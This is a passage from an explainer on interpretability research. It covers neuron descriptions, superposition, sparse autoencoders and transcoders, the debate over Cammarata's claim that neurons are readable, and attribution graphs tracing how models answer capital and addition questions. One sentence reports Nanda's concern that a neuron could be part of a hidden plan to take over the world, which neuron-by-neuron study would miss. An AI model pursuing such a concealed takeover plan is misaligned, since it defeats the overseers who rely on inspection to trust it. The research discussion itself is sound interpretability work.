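*Sparse Transformer* (Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina, 2026) uses a typical version of the third step. The language model GPT-4o-mini describes a neuron from the passages that activate it most strongly, then tries to sort 20 new passages by whether the neuron was active. It was active in ten of them, so guessing would score 50 per cent. The average score was 60.5 per cent for the neurons of an ordinary small transformer trained on children's stories.

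Even a high score on such a test can be less useful than it sounds, because the test has equal numbers of active and silent passages and real text does not. Suppose a neuron is active in one passage in 1,000, and the judge correctly classifies 95 per cent of active passages and 95 per cent of silent ones. Among 100,000 ordinary passages, the judge would flag 95 of the 100 active ones and wrongly flag 4,995 of the 99,900 silent ones. About 98 per cent of its flags would be wrong.

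Testing a description on the passages that inspired it gives flattering results. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, measured how flattering. They interpreted single weights instead of neurons, but the steps were much the same. For each weight, a language model wrote about 100 candidate rules, each a short program that picks out the positions in a text where the weight should matter. To score a rule, they removed the weight everywhere, restored it only where the rule applied, and calculated how much of the damage this repaired:

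$$\text{recovery} = 1 - \frac{L_{\text{rule}} - L_0}{L_{\text{removed}} - L_0}.$$

Here $L$ is the loss, the model's average penalty for its next-token predictions, and $L_0$ is the loss of the intact model. If removing the weight raises the loss from 2.00 to 2.10 and restoring it only where the rule applies lowers the loss to 2.02, recovery is 80 per cent. A rule passed if restoring the weight where the rule applied recovered at least 75 per cent of the damage and restoring it everywhere else recovered no more than 25 per cent. The rule also had to apply to no more than half of all positions, because a rule that applied everywhere would always meet the other two conditions.

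In Pythia-70m, an ordinary small language model, 12.0 per cent of the weights had a rule that passed on the text used to write it. On fresh text, 5.0 per cent passed, and only 0.4 per cent passed reliably over ten fresh samples.

Ablation can also mislead, because other neurons may compensate for the one switched off. In *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026) found six neurons in Llama-3.1-8B that make the model follow "an" with a word that starts with a vowel. Switching off all six changed most of these predictions considerably. But after the researchers switched off nearly all the other MLP neurons in the same six layers, switching off any one of the six neurons hardly changed the predictions.

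### How the threshold changes the verdict

A neuron's activation is a number, so researchers have to decide how large it must be to count. Nick Cammarata (2026), in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, describes a neuron whose strong activations are about the *Titanic*. Its weak ones also include other voyages, steam engines and other technology of the period. Here are some invented numbers for a neuron of this kind:

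| Lowest activation counted | Tokens | *Titanic* | Other voyages | Technology of the period | Anything else |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1,000 | 95% | 4% | 1% | 0% |
| 2 | 10,000 | 30% | 40% | 25% | 5% |
| 0.5 | 100,000 | 4% | 11% | 10% | 75% |

With a threshold of 5, this neuron looks specific to the *Titanic*. With a threshold of 2, it seems to respond to travel in the steam age more broadly, which a strict researcher would count as three related topics. With a threshold of 0.5, it shows no clear pattern. The neuron is the same in all three rows, so the share of neurons counted as having one role depends partly on the threshold the researcher picks.

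*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) found this effect in Google's Gemma 3 4B. Learned features are units that researchers build to replace neurons. The model's neurons were about as consistent as learned features when judged by their strongest activations, but noticeably less consistent when judged by samples from the whole range of activations.

Many recent models add a further complication. In these models a neuron computes two weighted sums of its input, $g$ and $u$, and its activation is

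$$a = \sigma(g)\,u.$$

The factor $\sigma(g)$ is never strongly negative, but $u$ can have either sign, so the activation can be strongly positive or strongly negative. The neuron adds its vector to the layer's output when the activation is positive and subtracts it when the activation is negative. Quite different texts may produce the two kinds of activation, so researchers often treat each neuron as two "poles" and describe them separately.

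### Polysemantic neurons and superposition

A neuron that responds to several apparently unrelated things is polysemantic. The best-known example comes from InceptionV1, an image-recognition network that Google built in 2014, where one neuron responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Neurons in language models seemed even harder to interpret. In 2023, Anthropic had people rate how interpretable the neurons of a one-layer language model were on a scale of 0 to 14. Cammarata notes that the median neuron got 0, meaning that the rater had no hypothesis about it.

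The leading explanation was superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by giving them overlapping directions. Two neurons are enough to show how this could work. Treat their activations as the coordinates of a point on a flat sheet, and give each of five features an arrow of length 1. If the arrows are evenly spaced, neighbours are 72 degrees apart:

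$$v_k = \big(\cos 72^\circ(k-1),\ \sin 72^\circ(k-1)\big), \qquad k = 1,\dots,5.$$

To represent a feature, the network sets the two activations to the coordinates of that feature's arrow. If two features are present, it adds their arrows. A later layer can read feature $k$ by taking the dot product of the activations with $v_k$. The dot product of two arrows of length 1 is the cosine of the angle between them, which is 0.31 for neighbours and −0.81 for arrows two steps apart.

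| Features present | Reading 1 | Reading 2 | Reading 3 | Reading 4 | Reading 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.31 | −0.81 | −0.81 | 0.31 |
| 1 and 2 | 1.31 | 1.31 | −0.50 | −1.62 | −0.50 |
| 1 and 3 | 0.19 | 0.62 | 0.19 | −0.50 | −0.50 |

Suppose the later layer treats every reading below 0.4 as zero. It then correctly detects a single feature or a pair of neighbouring features. But when features 1 and 3 are both present, it misses both and detects feature 2, which is absent. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity* gives a similar example, in which a network that represents "dog" and "heart" at the same time might decode the result as "apple".

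This seldom matters if the features are rare. If each is present in 1 per cent of texts, independently of the others, the chance that two or more are present is

$$1 - 0.99^5 - 5 \times 0.01 \times 0.99^4 \approx 0.001,$$

or about one text in 1,000. Half of the possible pairs are neighbours, which cause no error here, so the network makes a mistake in about one text in 2,000. In return, two neurons can represent five features instead of two. If each feature were present in half of all texts, two or more would be present 81 per cent of the time and the arrangement would be useless.

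Larger networks have much more room for features. GPT-2 XL's vectors have 1,600 dimensions, and two random directions in a space that size typically overlap by only about 0.025. A model could therefore represent far more than 1,600 features with little interference, as long as only a few are present at once.

In the example, the first neuron's activation is 1 for feature 1, 0.31 for features 2 and 5, and −0.81 for features 3 and 4, so it responds to all five features. Superposition makes neurons polysemantic, but, as *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* points out, a polysemantic neuron does not prove superposition. Two neurons might represent just two features, with arrows at 45 and 135 degrees. Both neurons would respond to both features because the arrows don't line up with the neurons, but the features would not interfere because the arrows are at right angles.

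### Sparse autoencoders and transcoders

If a model's features don't line up with its neurons, researchers have to find the right directions some other way. The most common tool is the sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites an activation vector $x$ as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. It first computes a strength $f_i$ for every feature in the dictionary and then tries to rebuild $x$ from them:

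$$f = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat x = W_{\text{dec}}f + b_{\text{dec}}.$$

Training adjusts the two matrices and the two constant vectors to lower

$$\lVert x - \hat x\rVert^2 + \lambda\sum_i f_i.$$

The first term penalises errors in the rebuilt vector. The second penalises using many features or strong ones, and the researcher sets its weight $\lambda$. If $\lambda$ is zero, the autoencoder could copy $x$ almost perfectly without finding anything meaningful. If $\lambda$ is too high, the autoencoder leaves out parts of $x$ that the model uses. A popular variant drops the second term and keeps only the $K$ largest strengths, setting the rest to zero.

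Suppose an autoencoder has learned the five arrows exactly and now receives the vector for features 1 and 3 together. It could use both features at strength 1, for a sparsity penalty of $2\lambda$. But $v_1 + v_3 = 0.62\,v_2$, so it can also rebuild the vector perfectly from feature 2 alone, for a penalty of $0.62\lambda$. Training favours the second answer, which is wrong here. No method could tell from this vector alone which features were active, because features 1 and 3 together produce the same activations as feature 2 at strength 0.62.

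A transcoder has the same structure as an autoencoder, but it is trained to predict an MLP layer's output from the layer's input, rather than to reproduce the vector it is given. It therefore has to imitate what the layer does.

Researchers normally don't know a model's true features, so it is hard to say whether either tool has found them. Korznikov and colleagues therefore built a small language model in which only eight neurons per layer can be active at a time, so that the layer's output is a sum of eight known vectors. They then trained both tools on one layer. On average, the transcoder feature closest to a true neuron's output vector had a cosine similarity to it of 0.71, where 1 would be a perfect match. The autoencoder's average was 0.47. Neither tool fully recovered the true features, even though both had the correct number of features and the correct number active, which researchers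 would not know for an ordinary model.

### Where learned features have disappointed

Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let’s Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques*, an overview from September 2026, recounts how the early optimism faded in 2024 and 2025. Teams that mapped the same model got different features. A feature that seemed to stand for God might also respond to any vaguely religious or awe-inspiring text, or to text with no logical connection to God. In practical work such as lie detection, using the features generally worked no better than simpler methods.

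Individual studies support much of this. Shabalin and Piotrowski cite a 2025 study in which Kantamneni and colleagues tested sparse autoencoders on 113 yes-or-no classification tasks and found that they did not outperform ordinary logistic regression. Shabalin and Piotrowski ran a similar comparison on eight transcoders, and the model's own neurons did at least as well as each of them. The evidence on steering, which means pushing a model's output towards a topic by changing its activations, is more contested. The AxBench paper reported that even simple baselines beat sparse autoencoders, but a reply listed alongside it in *Methodological disaster zone* argues that autoencoders can beat those baselines.

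Features can also depend on chance. Shabalin and Piotrowski trained transcoders on the same layer of Gemma 3 4B from different random starting weights. With about 32,000 features, some 9,800 had a close match in the other run. With a million features, only about 22,000 did, or 2 per cent. The other 98 per cent may still be meaningful, since two runs might divide one broad concept into different narrow ones. But researchers can't assume that a feature found in one run is a fixed part of the model.

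A good control would be to apply the same tool to a network with random weights. If the features look just as meaningful there, their appearance is no evidence that training put them in the network. Shabalin and Piotrowski report that transcoder features that did not correspond to any single neuron had changed less from their random starting weights than those that did, so part of what a transcoder finds may come from those starting weights. This is weaker evidence than the control would give, because the language model they studied was fully trained.

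### Cammarata's case for reading neurons directly

On 15 October 2026, Cammarata, a researcher at the interpretability company Goodfire, argued that the field had abandoned neurons by mistake. He had helped make the original case against them. He co-wrote the 2020 paper *Zoom In*, which introduced the cat-and-car neuron as a puzzle, and started the OpenAI project that tried to explain GPT-2 XL's neurons in 2023.

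He now thinks that the cat-and-car neuron detects a V shape, which a cat's pointed face shares with the front of a car. According to Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*, it also responds to fox faces and pool tables, but not to a dobermann's face or a snail's shell. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'* adds that rounded shapes push its activation the other way. Head Topics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions* reports that Cammarata revised the essay on 30 October to say that the neuron does still detect cats and cars, and that the V shape is what they have in common.

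People can nearly always find something that two images share, so a clever common description proves little by itself. The V-shape description is better because it makes predictions about things that are neither cats nor cars, and the foxes and pool tables fit those predictions. A blind test on thousands of new images would be stronger evidence than a few striking examples.

*Zoom In* also described a circuit in which a car feature seemed to spread into a set of unrelated dog neurons. At the time, Cammarata and his co-author Chris Olah thought this was superposition, in which the dog neurons together stored the car feature for later neurons to read out. Cammarata now says that no later neuron reads that combination and that, as far as he knows, nobody has published a second circuit of this kind.

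Cammarata's most interesting evidence is a set of retrained image networks. Researchers had found almost no interpretable neurons in the last layer of InceptionV1. Cammarata trained versions with later improvements to the architecture, keeping the training data and network size the same, and reports that 99 to 100 per cent of the neurons in that layer became easy to interpret. If a shortage of neurons had made the original layer hard to interpret, the same layer in a retrained network of the same size should have been hard to interpret too. He also trained networks over a 300-fold range of sizes. In the smaller ones, neurons covered broader concepts, such as one neuron for many kinds of car, instead of combining cars with something unrelated. However, these are all image networks, and he used his own standard for what is easy to interpret.

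He proposes that much of the remaining polysemanticity comes from "recursive generalization", in which a neuron branches out during training from what it already detects. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Someone who saw only the finished neuron might think "iy" and "do it yourself" were unrelated. In superposition, by contrast, any two concepts can share a neuron if they rarely occur together, so knowing one doesn't help in guessing the other. Researchers can distinguish the two explanations by saving copies of a model during training and checking whether each new meaning grew out of an earlier one.

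Some neurons seem to respond to a mixture of unrelated things only because the person studying them doesn't understand the text. Cammarata, quoted in the newsletter thezvi, describes a neuron that responded to "pr", to strings of Base64 (a way of writing data as seemingly random letters and digits) and to some Bengali. When decoded, the Base64 strings turned out to be "pr" words too.

### Why 1.7 and 90 per cent are not comparable

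In the essay, Cammarata writes that OpenAI's 2023 project found about 1.7 per cent of GPT-2 XL's neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. By a stricter measure, an explanation score of at least 0.8, the project's figure is about one in three hundred. In a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba, he estimates that roughly 90 per cent of neuron poles have one main job, about 7 per cent have two related jobs, and 2 to 4 per cent are not yet understood.

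The two studies differ too much for the rise from 1.7 to 90 per cent to be read as progress. The 2023 study tried to explain whole neurons in a model from 2019, while the 2026 audit counted poles in a much larger and newer model. If 90 per cent of poles had one main job, and the two poles of a neuron were independent, only 81 per cent of neurons would have one main job at each pole. The 2023 study scored automatic explanations on how well they predicted a neuron's activations, whereas the audit assessed whether the activations amounted to one main job. The tools for finding and writing descriptions had also improved, and Cammarata himself says that the audit's percentage varies with the threshold for weak activations and with what counts as one thing.

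A fairer comparison uses the same model. Hindustan Times reports that Cammarata went back to GPT-2 XL with modern AI tools and judged that about 70 per cent of a random sample of 500 neurons had just one main meaning. The sampling error is about 4 percentage points either way. GPT-2 XL had not changed since 2023, so the rise from 1.7 to 70 per cent must come from better tools, a more lenient standard, or both. Applying the 2023 score to the new descriptions would show how much each contributes.

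IBTimes UK reports that Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, found the work interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability". He thinks the essay defines a single-meaning neuron too loosely, and several of its examples still look polysemantic to him. Part of this disagreement is about definitions. If one neuron responds to "iy" and "do it yourself", Cammarata and Nanda could agree on every activation and on how the neuron developed, and still disagree about whether it has one meaning. Knowing how the neuron developed would help a researcher find the second meaning, but it would not show which of the two the model is using when the neuron is active.

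### Switching off the weak activations

On 10 November, Goodfire published a companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), including Cammarata, studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. For each token, they kept only the strongest activations in the experts the model had chosen, 320 out of 4,096, and set the other 92.2 per cent to zero. This raised the model's loss by 2.9 per cent.

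Tigges and colleagues find that neurons have most of their influence when their activation is above the 97th percentile or below the 3rd. These strong activations are also the easiest to describe. The finding matters to the argument about thresholds because describing a neuron from its strong activations would be misleading if the weak ones had most of the influence.

Whether a 2.9 per cent rise in loss is small depends on how much computation it would take to undo. Participants in a discussion on Lucius Bushnaq's shortform favour converting a change in loss into the computing power needed to produce it, though one warns that this is hard to do accurately. Suppose that ten times as much training computation lowers the loss by 11 per cent. A 2.9 per cent rise would then be like training the model with about 43 per cent less computation. The model would still be capable, but the missing activations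 would not be negligible.

Tigges and colleagues also grouped each neuron's activations by the other components that cause and use them, and called each group a mode. Most neurons had either a single mode or one that accounted for nearly all of their effect. One neuron, for example, responds to Colorado and has a rare second mode for tornadoes. They then used AI agents to write descriptions. Given a description, a judge could distinguish passages that activate the neuron from random text with 95 per cent accuracy. When a model predicted the neuron's strong activations token by token, the predictions repaired 73 per cent of the repairable damage from ablating it. The descriptions could also be used to write new text that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a body of 10 billion tokens.

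The last two tests are much better evidence than the first, because random text is easy to tell apart from text about Colorado. But if text written from a description strongly activates the neuron, this shows only that the description includes something the neuron responds to. The neuron may also respond to things the description leaves out.

The sparsity figures in the paper come from one model. inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, repeated the experiment on 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion parameters. The study fixed the rise in loss at 2.9 per cent and measured how many neurons a model has to keep for each token. In all four families of dense models, which use every neuron for every token, the larger models needed a smaller share. In Gemma 3, the share fell from 37.9 to 21.5 per cent. But the larger models have so many more neurons that the number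 needed still rose:

| Family | Sizes compared | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5-fold |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1-fold |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3-fold |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4-fold |

Both trends are real, and each side of the dispute can cite one. The falling share supports Cammarata's view that larger models have more specialised neurons. The rising number means that anyone trying to explain a single token has more to read.

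The same study finds that Goodfire's 7.8 per cent depends partly on which neurons the researchers counted. Goodfire's model also has a shared expert that processes every token, which the researchers left untouched. With that expert's neurons included, the model kept about 18 per cent. It would need 12 per cent if the strongest were chosen from all the neurons together. In two other mixture-of-experts models, the neurons looked selective partly because the model sends similar tokens to the same expert. They looked almost as selective when inneratom-ai instead sorted the tokens with a standard clustering algorithm. The group had not yet run this check on Goodfire's model. It is little known, and the study is its first post. It says it will test the 90 per cent claim next.

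### Neurons and transcoders compared

Even if neurons are readable, learned features might be more so. Shabalin and Piotrowski, working at Anthropic and its fellows programme, compared the two in 13 open transcoders for Gemma, Qwen and Llama models. They found that many transcoder features are close copies of single neurons. They call a feature a neuron feature if its input and output directions both have a cosine similarity above about 0.6 or 0.7 to those of the same neuron. In the late layers of the Gemma models, neuron features make up 5.9 to 37.1 per cent of the dictionary but account for 58 to 83 per cent of all feature activations. Their share of the dictionary rises with model size. Neuron features were also the most likely to reappear when the researchers retrained a transcoder.

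Whether neurons or learned features do better depends on the test. The researchers replaced an MLP layer with either a transcoder or only the layer's strongest neurons, and measured how far the model's next-token probabilities moved. The neurons did worse at first, but did better than the transcoder once the researchers trained an extra matrix to correct the neurons' combined output. The transcoder still rebuilt the layer's output more accurately, so some of what it captures has little effect on the model's predictions. The matrix is a fairly small addition, but it means the version that did best was not quite the original network.

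Transcoders were clearly better than neurons at detecting narrow concepts. For each of 1,500 two-word phrases, Shabalin and Piotrowski picked the transcoder feature and the neuron that best detected it, then looked at the text that activated each most strongly. That text contained the phrase 75.6 per cent of the time for transcoder features and almost never for neurons. In a mixture-of-experts model, which has many more neurons, the figure for neurons was 20.1 per cent. Transcoders also had few neuron features in the early layers, so the case for reading neurons directly is strongest for the second half of a model.

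Other directions may be better than neurons too. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* compared the neurons of AlexNet, an early image network, with its principal components, the directions along which its activations vary most. The principal components gave more complete explanations, and people in a user study found them easier to interpret. Cammarata could reply that this result is due to AlexNet's architecture, which is older than InceptionV1's. Even so, a neuron can have a sensible description without being the best unit for describing the network.

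### Models trained to be readable

Developers could also avoid the problem by training models whose parts have to specialise. Korznikov and colleagues built a small model that has 8,192 neurons in each layer and sets all but the eight most active to zero. In the test where GPT-4o-mini separates passages that activate a neuron from passages that don't, the small model's neurons scored 86.6 per cent, against 60.5 per cent for an ordinary transformer with the same loss. An ordinary transformer with just as many neurons as the small model scored 66.7 per cent, so most of the gain comes from limiting how many are active. One of the small model's neurons responds to planning verbs such as "brainstorm", another to the moral at the end of a story, and another to loud noises.

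The cost is size. The sparse model needed eight times as many neurons per layer as the ordinary one to reach the same loss. Korznikov and colleagues fitted a formula to 35 models with different widths $M$ and numbers of active neurons $K$:

$$\text{loss} \approx 1.696\,M^{-0.038}K^{-0.015}.$$

By this formula, cutting the active neurons from 64 to 8 requires a layer about 2.3 times as wide. That seems practical, but all 35 models have five layers and were trained only on simple children's stories, so they are very different from a chat assistant.

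The same model provides some evidence that superposition can happen. When Korznikov and colleagues trained an ordinary MLP layer to imitate the sparse one, each neuron in the imitation mixed about 150 of the original neurons. This shows that unrelated things can end up in the same neuron when space is short. But the experiment forced the compression of a layer designed to be sparse, so it doesn't show that ordinary training mixes unrelated things to the extent that researchers used to think.

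Another approach sets most of a model's weights to zero. In two such models, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim found rules that held reliably on new text for 15.0 and 9.6 per cent of the remaining weights, compared with 1.5 and 0.4 per cent in two ordinary models. Most of the remaining weights still had no reliable rule.

### Describing the parts and understanding the computation

If Cammarata's estimate is right and nine in ten poles have one main job that can be described in a sentence, a catalogue of neurons would be very useful. It would still leave out how strongly each neuron acts on a particular prompt, what later neurons do with the result, how attention moves information between positions, and what the remaining tenth of poles contribute. If 286,000 neurons matter for one token and a tenth of them have no clear job, the catalogue would leave nearly 29,000 unexplained.

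Nanda's main worry, according to Hindustan Times, is that researchers may make sense of some of what a neuron does but will find it hard to guarantee a complete picture. A neuron that recognises pointed objects could have a different role when it is active together with one for socks, and might even be part of a plan to take over the world. Collecting the texts that activate each neuron separately would not reveal this role, because it depends on both neurons being active.

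Shilov and colleagues, most of whom also work at Goodfire, searched Llama-3.1-8B for groups of up to 128 neurons that work together to produce a prediction. Each group had to be necessary, meaning that removing it changed the prediction, and sufficient, meaning that the prediction stayed the same when they kept the group and removed nearly all the other MLP neurons in the same layers. On 10.3 per cent of new prompts, some group passed both tests for at least one layer, compared with 3 per cent for a random baseline. On 3.3 per cent, a group passed for at least twelve of the model's 32 layers. Many of the groups handle simple things such as common phrases, closing brackets and grammar. The researchers warn that their method may have missed groups, so 10.3 per cent is not an upper limit on what neurons can explain.

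Cammarata expects the work to get easier as it proceeds. As researchers understand more neurons, each new explanation has to fit the ones around it, as in a crossword. He suggests that understanding a whole network may be easier than understanding only the parts that matter most. In passages that thezvi quotes, Cammarata says that a network's own mechanisms should at least be part of the interpretability toolkit. He calls it "highly speculative" that they might be most of what interpretability needs.

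## Tracing how one answer is computed

To explain how a model reaches a particular answer, researchers have to follow the prompt through the layers and find which parts act on which. The best-known method is the attribution graph, a diagram of the steps behind a single output token, which Anthropic introduced in two papers in March 2025. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey et al., 2025) sets out the method, and *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) applies it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, then the company's lightweight commercial model.

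### How to build an attribution graph

The procedure has six steps:

1. Replace the MLP layers with transcoder features, which imitate the layers' outputs. In this version, a feature reads the model's vector at one layer and can write to the MLP output of that layer and of every later one. The transcoder for Haiku had 30 million features, with an average of 235 active at each token.
2. Run the original model on the prompt and record how far the features' output is from the real MLP output at each layer and position. Add the difference back as an "error node".
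3. Record the attention weights from the same run and treat them as constants, along with the factors that rescale the vectors.
4. Calculate how much each active feature contributes to each later feature and to the output.
5. Prune the graph by removing the nodes and connections with little influence on the output, then group features that play the same role.
6. Change the activations of some of these groups in the original model and check whether the effects match the graph.

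After the second and third steps, the substitute gives exactly the same output as the original model on this prompt. The error nodes guarantee this match, so it is not evidence that the substitute works in the same way. Without error nodes, the best transcoder for a small 18-layer model chose the same next token as the original on about half of the test prompts.

Fixing the attention weights makes the fourth step simple. Between one feature and the next, only additions and multiplications by constants remain, so the contribution of feature $s$ to feature $t$ is

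$$A_{s\to t} = a_s\,w_{s\to t},$$

where $a_s$ is the activation of $s$ and $w_{s\to t}$ is the strength of the connection on this prompt. The contributions add up to the total input of $t$, which becomes active if the total exceeds its threshold. Here are some invented numbers for a feature that makes the model write "Austin":

| Source | Activation | Connection | Contribution | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
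| "Texas" | 2.0 | 0.6 | 1.2 | 52% |
| "say a capital" | 1.5 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 26% |
| "Dallas" | 1.0 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 13% |
| Error node | – | – | 0.2 | 9% |

To decide what to prune, the method also counts indirect influence by multiplying the shares along each path and adding the results. If "Texas" supplies 52 per cent of the input to "Austin" and gets 80 per cent of its own input from "Dallas", the path through "Texas" contributes 0.52 × 0.8, or about 42 per cent. Adding the 13 per cent that "Dallas" supplies directly brings its total share of the input to "Austin" to 55 per cent.

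An unpruned graph can have millions of connections even for a short prompt. Pruning at the default settings removes about nine in ten nodes and reduces the share of the behaviour that the graph explains by about 20 per cent. Researchers then group the remaining features by hand. In one prompt, they grouped three features that responded to the word "digital" in different contexts, because only the word's first letter mattered.

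### The capital of the state containing Dallas

Haiku correctly completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". As with other two-step questions, the answer alone doesn't show whether the model worked out the state first or had memorised a sentence linking the two cities.

In the graph, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, and features for the word "capital" activate a group that makes the model name a capital city. The Texas features and this group then both activate another group, which makes the model write "Austin". The graph also contains a shortcut that bypasses the Texas features, so the model seems to use both routes at once.

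Lindsey and colleagues tested this in the original model by inhibiting one group of features at a time, setting each feature to a negative multiple of its usual activation. Inhibiting "Dallas" weakened "Texas" but hardly affected "say a capital", and the model named other state capitals instead. Inhibiting "capital" weakened "say a capital" but left "Texas" largely unchanged. When they inhibited "say a capital", the model completed the sentence with something other than a capital.

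For a more demanding test, the researchers built a second graph for the same sentence with Oakland in place of Dallas. In this graph, "California" and "say Sacramento" replaced "Texas" and "say Austin". When the researchers returned to the Dallas prompt, inhibited the Texas features and activated the California ones, the model answered "Sacramento".

This is much better evidence than the inhibition tests, because damaging almost any important part of a model will change its answer, but few interventions will produce a particular different answer. If the model had only memorised a link from Dallas to Austin, we would not expect adding California to make it answer Sacramento. The researchers also chose the groups and their labels before measuring the effects. Other swaps worked too, though replacing Texas with a place that is not an American state required a stronger intervention.

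Lindsey and colleagues treat changes in the model's answer as the most important check, because the effects on features inside the model are weaker evidence. They held activations at their altered values up to a chosen layer, so direct effects before that layer match the graph automatically. They also usually tried several layers and reported the one with the largest effect.

### Adding 36 and 59

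Haiku adds two-digit numbers by a method that nobody teaches at school. When it completes "calc: 36+59=", the graph shows separate paths for the rough size of the sum and for its last digit:

| Path | Feature that combines the two numbers | Feature for the sum |
|---|---|---|
| Rough size | something near 36 plus something near 60 | near 92 |
| Last digit | a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 | ends in 5 |

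The numbers that end in 5 include 85, 95 and 105, and 95 is closest to 92. The rough path's estimate only has to be within 5 of the true sum for the right number to be closest. A third path of intermediate precision helps with this. The model's own description of its method, which includes carrying the one, matches none of these paths.

Ameisen and colleagues call the combining features lookup tables, and explain why the model needs them. Each of their features adds up an input from the first number and an input from the second, and becomes active if the total is high enough. If $f(x,y)$ is the total for $x+y$, then

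$$f(1,4) + f(2,3) = f(1,3) + f(2,4).$$

A feature that detects every sum of 5 would need a high total for both 1+4 and 2+3. But the totals for 1+3 and 2+4 are made up of the same four contributions, so at least one of them would also be high, and the feature would wrongly respond to a sum of 4 or 6. The model therefore needs more than one step to detect a sum in general. It first has to detect particular combinations, such as "ends in 6 plus ends in 9", and a later feature can then respond to all the combinations whose sums end in 5.

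Interventions mostly supported this account. Reversing the sign of the "ends in 6" features disrupted the last-digit path but mostly spared the one for rough size. The model confidently answered 98, with the tens digit still right. This shows that the two paths are separate, but not exactly what the model computes when one of them is damaged. Using the 9 twice would explain the 98, because 9+9 ends in 8. But suppressing the "ends in 9" features led the model to answer 91, and using the 6 twice would have given 92.

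The same "6 plus 9" feature also responds to text with no obvious connection to arithmetic, such as a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The first volume appeared in 1960, so volume 36 should date from 1959 + 36, or 1995. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced the feature with one for "9 plus 9", the model's predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998. This is good evidence that the model has a general method for adding last digits, because the model is unlikely to have memorised a separate rule for academic journals.

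### Twenty-eight neurons in Llama

*Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) traced addition in another model, Llama-3.1-8B, to a small set of its own neurons, without a transcoder. The researchers asked the model questions such as "What is six months after August?". The model represents months as points in a circle, so it might get the right answer by moving six steps round the circle from August to February. Alternatively, it might compute 8 + 6 = 14 and then convert 14 into February, which also gives the right answer.

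The researchers looked for where the model turns the two inputs into a result. With a method called distributed alignment search, they found a few directions in the model's vector that carry one piece of information, such as the starting month. They tested these directions by copying their values from one prompt to another. For example, copying the starting month from "six months after October" into "two months after April" should make the model answer "December". This worked nearly every time just before the MLP at layer 18. Just after that MLP, the success rate for months was about 80 percentage points lower, and the researchers could copy the result instead. The same happened with weekdays, hours and plain sums.

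To distinguish the two methods, the researchers copied the result from a question about months into a plain sum such as "3+5=". For a question whose answer was February, the copied result would be just the second month if the model had moved round the circle, but 14 if it had added. In over 60 per cent of cases, the model wrote the predicted sum or that sum plus 100, and it never wrote a month. It also distinguished 3 from 15, although both stand for March. Copying the result of "6+8=" into a question about months made the model answer "February".

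When Llama gave the wrong month, the copied result was still the correct sum 63 per cent of the time. In those cases, the model had apparently done the addition but failed to convert the sum into a month, such as 30 into June for "twenty months after October".

In layer 18, Feucht and colleagues identified the 28 neurons, about 0.2 per cent of the layer, whose output vectors point most strongly in the directions that carry the sum. Ablating them cut accuracy on plain addition from 95 to 24 per cent, while ablating all the other neurons in the layer cut it only to 86 per cent, with most of the new errors involving two large numbers.

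Each of these neurons responds in a regular cycle as the sum increases, with a period of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 or 100. Neurons with the same period together represent the sum's position in that cycle. For the question "four hours after 18:00", the sum is 22, which is even, 2 more than a multiple of 5 and 2 more than a multiple of 10. Combining these positions narrows down the answer. When the researchers ablated only the two neurons with period 2, which separate odd sums from even ones, the model became less certain and gave more probability to neighbouring numbers.

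In Llama, a neuron's activation is the product of two quantities. In questions about months, days or hours, about 17 of the 28 neurons compute one quantity from each input, so the multiplication combines the inputs. In one neuron, the first quantity is large when the starting hour is a multiple of five, and the second is large when the number of hours to add is one more than a multiple of five. Because of this multiplication, the argument that Haiku's features need a lookup step does not apply directly to Llama's neurons.

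Both models split addition into simpler steps and combine the results, and in both, one step tracks the last digit. In Haiku's graph, this step appears as a lookup table, while in Llama several overlapping cycles track the digit. The models may differ, or the two methods may describe similar computations in different terms. Ameisen and colleagues point out that some important features in their graphs, such as one for numbers that begin with 95, can't be described as cycles. Applying both methods to the same model would show how much of the difference comes from the method.

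Feucht and colleagues studied a single model and did not work out how later layers turn 14 into February. Shilov and colleagues used a different method and found many of the same neurons. They ranked the neurons in Llama by multiplying each one's activation by how much a small change in that activation affects the log-probability of the model's answer. For arithmetic prompts, the top 40 neurons included 61 to 93 per cent of those that Feucht and colleagues identified. Shilov and colleagues also found eight neurons in layers 18 and 19 that were, as a group, necessary and sufficient within those layers on a range of addition prompts. Ablating them changed the model's completion of "43 active cases (40 at the border and" from "three" to "four".

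Native neurons can form circuits for other tasks too. Shilov and colleagues report that Aryaman Arora and colleagues (2026) traced how a model makes verbs agree with their subjects, and that the neuron circuits were about as small and as accurate as circuits of learned features. A circuit made of neurons can't be an artefact of a substitute network, but it may be harder to interpret. In Anthropic's own comparison in 2025, transcoder features scored higher than neurons on every measure of interpretability and completeness.

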